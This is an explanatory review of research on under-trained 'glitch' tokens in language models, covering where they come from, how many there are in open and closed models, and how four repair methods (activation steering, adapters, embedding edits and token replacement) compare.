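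Reusing a tokenizer on different text leaves more tokens untrained. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, whose tokenizer it shares. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and has over 17 times as many as GPT-NeoX 20B. A large vocabulary also increases the number. Qwen's developers extended an OpenAI tokenizer from about 100,000 tokens to over 150,000, and the confirmed tokens include inherited code fragments and rare Chinese and Korean characters that the developers added.

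The counts also depend on the model. Gemma 2B and 7B share a vocabulary, but 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens. Differences in training text may contribute, but a larger model may also be better at copying a token from the prompt despite a poor embedding. The confirmed count therefore does not measure how many tokens were absent from training.

Land and Bartolo's typical range of 0.1 to 1% depends partly on their cutoff. They tested only the top 2% of tokens, so no result could be much higher than 2%. The cutoff made little difference for OLMo, but 83% of Qwen1.5 32B's candidates failed, so there were probably more failures below the cutoff in its ranking.

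#### Where the tokens came from

The text sample used to train the tokenizer for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace tokens to their source. Several long tokens came from a single document that illustrated the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating placeholder Latin. Others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect, came from a list of Wordle solutions in one code file. Byte-pair encoding counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one repetitive file can add several tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document can contribute to a count.

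Errors in preparing text produce other untrained tokens. The Yi 9B vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled "\n", the code for a new line. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the new line appears untrained, including the tab. Rumbelow and Watkins's lists for GPT-2 contain many of the same characters. Tabs are common in source code and copied tables, so a user could give GPT-2 an untrained token without typing anything unusual.

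StarCoder2 also lacks a token for the byte F1, which is legal in UTF-8 but hardly ever used. When the byte occurs, the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-document token. The model then receives a well-trained token with the wrong meaning, so a search for untrained embeddings would not detect the fault.

### Why the 2026 counts are so much higher

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models and classified between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2) as glitch tokens. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, with one request per test.

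Spelling and counting require knowledge that ordinary text rarely provides, so a model can fail these tasks on words it otherwise uses correctly. Tang and colleagues respond that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so a failure is largely specific to the token. The cause may still not be lack of training, since some trained words are longer or harder to spell than others.

They also recalculated their counts for the repetition task alone. The table gives these counts as shares of the vocabulary for six of the models.

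| Model | Fails at least one task | Fails repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.17% | 9.15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.38% | 7.84% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.75% | 8.29% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.42% | 8.95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 6.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.50% | 9.56% |

Across all ten models, 45% of the glitch tokens passed the repetition task and failed only spelling, counting or both. Spelling and counting also depend more than repetition on the model's general ability. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8-billion-parameter version, but it has 28% fewer glitch tokens by the full definition and 14% fewer by repetition alone. For the two Gemma models, which also share a vocabulary, the differences are 25% and 7%.

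#### The rest of the gap

The spelling and counting tasks explain only part of the gap. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B still fails to repeat 9.15% of its vocabulary in Tang and colleagues' test, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 0.43% for Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. Differences between the repetition tests must account for most of the rest.

Tang and colleagues include the token once in their request, and the answer must match it byte for byte. If the model gives the right token a probability of 30% and another token 40%, it writes the wrong one and fails. With the same 30%, the token would easily pass Land and Bartolo's test. Land and Bartolo also show the model many copies of the token, so it is more likely to repeat a fragment such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", unchanged.

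Exact matching may also penalise small formatting errors. Many tokens begin with a space, and Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even for normal tokens. They therefore varied the spacing and quotation marks in their prompts. Tang and colleagues' vocabulary-wide test also includes tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out.

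The broad definition still identifies tokens that can cause trouble in use. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested them in three more practical tasks. Average accuracy was 43.7% for questions about a named thing, 39.5% for exact copying and 52.6% for completing names in code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens and completed all three correctly on the rest.

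Tang and colleagues show a model in which "Fortawesome", part of the name of a widely used icon library, is a glitch token. When they asked about it, the model gave a fluent but false answer, describing a game about building forts, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. When they added a space, so that the tokenizer produced the familiar tokens for "fort awesome", the model described the icon library. The model evidently had the knowledge but could not retrieve it from the single token.

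### Models without public weights

Researchers outside the company can't measure a closed model's embedding rows, so they have to rely on the model's answers. Land and Bartolo asked such models to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code and copy each one exactly. The passwords contained tokens likely to be under-trained. The coding task gives the model a clear reason to copy a strange string instead of correcting or explaining it.

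To test OpenAI's models, Land and Bartolo took many of their candidate tokens from Llama 3, Qwen and StableLM2, open models that share or extend the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every OpenAI model they tried that was older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. Some models wrote a different string and then couldn't tell it apart from the original. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer, but they found problem tokens there too, including fragments of Chinese lottery advertisements.

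The published tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 contains long tokens that are part of even longer ones, and these are likely to be leftovers of merges. Claude 2.1 failed on some of them when tested. None caused failures in the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits earlier evidence, from a leaked version, that the model was derived from Llama 2 70B. Failures of this kind can show which tokenizer a company used, but not how often a token occurred in the training text.

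The same limitation applies to recent reports. Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. For GPT-5 they cite a 2025 post by Lennart Finke about what gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, reveals about the company's training data. Anyone can calculate the lengths of gpt-oss's embedding rows and compare them with the model's behaviour. GPT-5's weights are not public, so candidate glitch tokens found in gpt-oss can be tested on GPT-5 only through prompts.

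For the other two models, Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 LessWrong post by Hruss about glitch text in Opus 5, and a bug report on OpenAI's forum about endless token repetition in "ChatGPT 6". The weights of both models are closed. Land and Bartolo saw older OpenAI models fall into repetition when given under-trained tokens, so an untrained row is a possible cause of the repetition, but models can also get stuck in loops on ordinary text. Researchers outside OpenAI could at most check whether the loop starts only with one particular token and stops when the same text is split into smaller tokens.

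## What repairs and internal measurements show about the cause

A survey can count the tokens a model fails on, but it doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. Researchers can test a part by changing only that part and checking whether the model then handles the token normally. If it does, the failure depended on that part, although the fault may have started elsewhere. Researchers have tried changing the activations in the later layers, adding a few trained weights to those layers, editing the token's embedding row, and replacing the token with others that spell the same text. Each method repairs many glitch tokens, but most of those tokens had probably received some training.

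### Differences inside the model

For *GlitchProber*, researchers asked Llama 2 7B Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the model's internal values for prompts containing these tokens and for prompts containing an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens.

They looked at the attention weights and at two sets of values in the feed-forward blocks. Llama's feed-forward block multiplies its input by two matrices. It passes one product through a nonlinear function to form the gate, then multiplies the gate by the other product, entry by entry. The gate values and the products they multiply formed dense clusters for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens.

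Attention weights in some heads also differed between normal and glitch tokens. In the Qwen 7B examples, most weights were between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral 7B, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. A random vector should disturb attention differently for each token, so a shift in the same direction across many tokens suggests that they have something else in common, perhaps that they are all word fragments.

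The researchers compared layers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match another. In Llama 2, the distance between glitch and normal tokens was greatest in layers 19 to 31, near the output. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Mistral 7B, where the gap grew with depth and was larger in the feed-forward values than in the attention outputs.

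Both groups conclude that the later layers amplify the disturbance. However, the researchers chose the glitch tokens because the model gave the wrong output for them. The later layers prepare the output, so their values would have to differ no matter where the fault began. The distance would also increase if activations were generally larger in later layers, because it depends on the size of the values.

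The small early differences don't show that the first layers process glitch tokens normally, either. According to the earlier calculations, a noise row should give arbitrary results from the first attention block onward. If each token's values are wrong in a different way, the values across thousands of such tokens can still look much like those for normal tokens.

The differences between the groups are also too small to identify individual tokens reliably. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise glitch tokens from the internal values, then checked each token it flagged by asking the model to repeat it. The scores before and after this check imply that about half the flagged tokens in Llama 2, and about 70% in Gemma 2B, were normal.

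### Correcting the activations

GlitchProber's repair pushes the feed-forward values toward those of normal tokens. The program finds the neurons that are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens and those that are inactive for all of them. When the prompt contains a glitch token, it adds a constant β to the values of the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive by a constant α. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

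With this repair, the models could repeat an average of 50.06% of their glitch tokens, ranging from 37.60% in Mistral 7B to 62.58% in Llama 2. The researchers calculated α and β for each model from the average difference between glitch and normal tokens. When they used the same values for every model (α = 4 and β = 1.5), the average fell to 36.79%, but Llama 2 still repeated 59.22%, so its repair evidently didn't require an exact match to normal activations.

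The correction uses the same two constants for every glitch token in a model, so it contains no information about which string the model should write. When the repair works, that information must already be in the model's internal vectors, and the layers must be able to turn it into the right output. A network should rarely be able to do this for a token it never saw in training. Most of the repaired tokens therefore probably received some training, and the model failed to use what it had learned about them.

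Fan and colleagues found that the method also reduced Yi 6B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 40.71 to 11.22. Their simple implementation slowed Llama 2 from about 66 tokens per second to 12.

### Training a small adapter

Fan and colleagues added LoRA adapters to the two feed-forward matrices in the same later layers. A switch turns the adapters on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. In Llama 2, adapters of this size in ten layers contain about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model's total.

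The adapters' training data paired requests to repeat glitch tokens with the correct answers. After training, the models could repeat an average of 86.88% of these tokens, from 69.38% in Gemma 2B to 94.80% in Mistral 7B. However, the test used the same tokens and prompt as the training data, so the adapters may have learned a general method for copying unusual tokens or memorised thousands of answers. Testing them on glitch tokens left out of the training data would help distinguish these explanations.

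The vectors that reach the later layers must differ enough for the adapters to tell the tokens apart, so the model hasn't lost the identity of most of these tokens by layer 19. The result is weak evidence of where the fault begins, because a trained adapter can compensate for either a poor embedding row or a problem in the layers.

### Editing only the embedding row

GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding row and leaves the layers unchanged. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a repair that needs no training. The version that Tang and colleagues used for comparison in their GlitchPatch paper mixes the token's row with the rows of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It varies the proportions in steps of 10% and keeps a new row only if the model then behaves correctly.

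Replacing the token's embedding row while leaving the layers unchanged is the most direct test of the row. If the model then handles the token correctly, the old row was at least part of the problem. The result is less specific when input and output embeddings are tied, because the replacement also changes the row that scores the token as an output.

### Replacing the token

The remaining approach represents the same text with different tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would leave each one in two pieces. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B.

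However, the deletions broke many normal tokens, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen. For example, Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" using the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on that word. A model can therefore fail these tests on a common word just because of how the tokenizer splits it.

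GlitchPatch avoids this damage by leaving the tokenizer unchanged, so "Infrastructure" remains one token. After tokenization, it replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same bytes.

To choose the replacement, a program lists the possible sequences and ranks them by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail short tests. It then tries up to eight sequences in full prompts. A sequence must pass three basic tests of repetition, spelling and counting. Twelve other prompts determine its score:

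U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8

P is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token. F is the number of failures the replacement fixes, R is the number of passes it turns into failures, and A is the number of tokens it adds.

Suppose the model passes five of the twelve prompts with "rastructure" as a single token. The splits and results here are invented to show the calculation. Replacing the token with "ra" and "structure" fixes six of the seven failures, breaks nothing and adds one token:

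U = 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.498

Splitting it into "r", "ast" and "ructure" fixes all seven failures but breaks one earlier pass and adds two tokens:

U = 7/12 − 2 × 1/5 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.178

The program chooses "ra" and "structure" because the score penalises new failures heavily. It saves the replacement only if the score is above 0.05 and the model passes four further prompts. Whenever the token "rastructure" appears later, the model receives "ra" and "structure" instead.

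#### Why the choice of pieces matters

A successful replacement shows that the model can handle the string, so the failure depended on the single token. This extends the earlier finding that GPT-J copied nonsense strings made of familiar pieces but not most glitch tokens. Replacement bypasses the token's row and whatever the layers learned, or failed to learn, about that row, so it can't separate their effects.

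In three models, splitting each glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only 48 to 54% of them, even with no limit on the number of pieces, while GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89%. Smaller pieces might help partly by revealing more of the spelling, but this is probably not the main reason. If it were, splitting into single characters or bytes should work best.

Part of the method's advantage comes from testing several sequences. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fix rate was 71.83% when the program tested only the highest-ranked sequence and 87.50% when it tested eight. The prompts used to select a replacement are worded differently from those in the final evaluation but test the same three skills, so the final score may favour this method.

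GlitchPatch can't repair 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens because no acceptable sequence of other tokens spells the same text. These are mainly single bytes and other short units, and they probably include bytes that never occur in valid text, which are among the few tokens that are almost certainly untrained. GlitchPatch also leaves special tokens unchanged, so its results provide little evidence about the clearest examples of untrained rows.

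### The four repairs compared

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on ten models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Mistral 7B. They counted a token as fixed if the model passed the repetition, spelling and counting tests after the repair.

| Method | What it changes | Average fixed | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in later feed-forward blocks | 24.63% | 12.35 to 36.19% |
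| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding row | 58.39% | 50.77 to 66.37% |
| GlitchCleaner | Small adapters in later feed-forward blocks | 70.73% | 59.12 to 81.28% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.10% | 80.50 to 91.04% |

The order was the same in every model. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed repetition, the averages fell by two or three percentage points, but the order did not change.

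These percentages add up to well over 100%, so some tokens must respond to more than one method, and the percentages can't show how much each part of the model contributes to the problem. On average, at least 43% of the glitch tokens must respond to both GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch (58.39 + 85.10 − 100). The methods also differ in how much they can change. GlitchCleaner is trained on correct answers, while GlitchProber only adjusts selected neurons by fixed amounts.

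The results also depend on who runs the test. Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner fixed 95.09% of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, but Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%. One likely reason is that Fan and colleagues tested the adapters on the prompt used to train them. Tang and colleagues helped develop GlitchEdit and ran all the rival methods themselves. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated the comparison.

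### What GlitchEdit shows about untrained rows

GlitchEdit's average of 58% is good evidence that many glitch tokens have unsuitable embedding rows. It doesn't show that those rows are untrained, because Tang and colleagues didn't sort the tokens by training history.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fix rate depends little on the least trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates as under-trained in the earlier Llama 3 8B. If all 556 are among the 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, they make up only 2.5% of them. Even all 2,540 candidates would make up less than 12%. GlitchEdit left 8,995 glitch tokens unrepaired, so it could have failed on all of these candidates and still fixed 59% of the glitch tokens.

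GlitchEdit seems poorly suited to untrained rows. A partly trained row may lie near tokens with a similar meaning or spelling, and moving it toward them could strengthen useful features. But the nearest neighbours of a random vector have little in common with each other or with the token's text, so mixing in their rows would give the token an unrelated meaning. A row that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero keeps its random direction, so its neighbours are no more useful. Most of the tokens that GlitchEdit repairs have therefore probably had some training.

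The 42% of tokens that GlitchEdit doesn't fix could still have faulty rows, since the program tries only mixtures of existing rows. When Dobler and colleagues trained rows for new tokens with the layers frozen, models could define most of those tokens correctly. A suitable row can therefore be enough even for a token the layers have never seen, although it may need information that no nearby row contains.

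Researchers could learn how these repairs affect untrained tokens by applying them to OLMo, whose training data is public, and comparing fix rates for tokens that never occur in that data, occur a few times or occur often. If a token that never occurred worked after an edit to its embedding row alone, that would be much stronger evidence about the cause than the current average.

### The cost of leaving glitch tokens in place

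Tang and colleagues repeated their three practical tasks (answering questions about a named thing, copying exactly and completing names in code) after GlitchPatch replaced the glitch tokens. The sample was random, so it included tokens that the repair couldn't fix.

Average accuracy across the three tasks was 45.2% with the original tokens and 67.8% after replacement. Copying improved most, by 26 percentage points. Editing the rows with GlitchEdit raised the average to 51.9%, a gain less than a third as large as the gain from replacement. The study doesn't compare these scores with scores for normal tokens on the same tasks, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the glitch tokens.

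Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answers about named things were relevant. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 94% of a sample of 50 answers. A relevant answer could still contain errors, so the relevance score doesn't fully measure factual accuracy. The copying test is more reliable because a program can check the text directly.

#### Predicting text around a glitch token

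To measure how replacement affects ordinary prediction, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra write passages of about 200 tokens, each containing one glitch token in its first half. They used 1,000 glitch tokens for each of the ten models. Replacement changes the number of tokens, so they divided the total loss by the number of bytes in the passage. Replacement reduced this loss per byte by 8.4% on average.

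Much of the fall probably comes from predicting the string itself. A model may give a glitch token an extremely low probability as an output, which adds a large loss at that position. When the string consists of familiar tokens, the model can assign it a much higher probability.

Loss on the text after the string is a better test of how well the model processed the string. Tang and colleagues found that loss fell by 3.8% on the next 32 tokens, which the replacement left unchanged. If loss on the rest of the text after the string fell by no more than this, that text accounts for less than half of the 8.4% improvement. The remainder must come from the string itself, because replacement can't affect the predictions before it.

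The passages were written to include unusual strings, so they don't show how much glitch tokens raise the loss on typical text. But the 3.8% is useful evidence that these tokens interfere with later predictions, not just with the model's ability to write them.

#### Effects on the rest of a prompt

Glitch tokens had little effect when the answer depended on other words. Tang and colleagues again used GPT-5.6-Terra to write sentences containing a glitch token, then asked about the normal words nearby. Across three models, average accuracy was 89.4% with the original tokens and 89.3% with replacements. This agrees with the earlier explanation that models remain fluent because a poor vector at one position leaves most of the information from the rest of the prompt intact.

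Replacing glitch tokens in harmful requests also made the models less likely to give unsafe replies.

Glitch tokens seldom affected results on ordinary benchmarks. Tang and colleagues checked four, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, though the share was 7.6% for programming. GlitchPatch made a replacement in 489 cases across the ten models. Five wrong answers became right, two right answers became wrong, and the other 482 results stayed the same.
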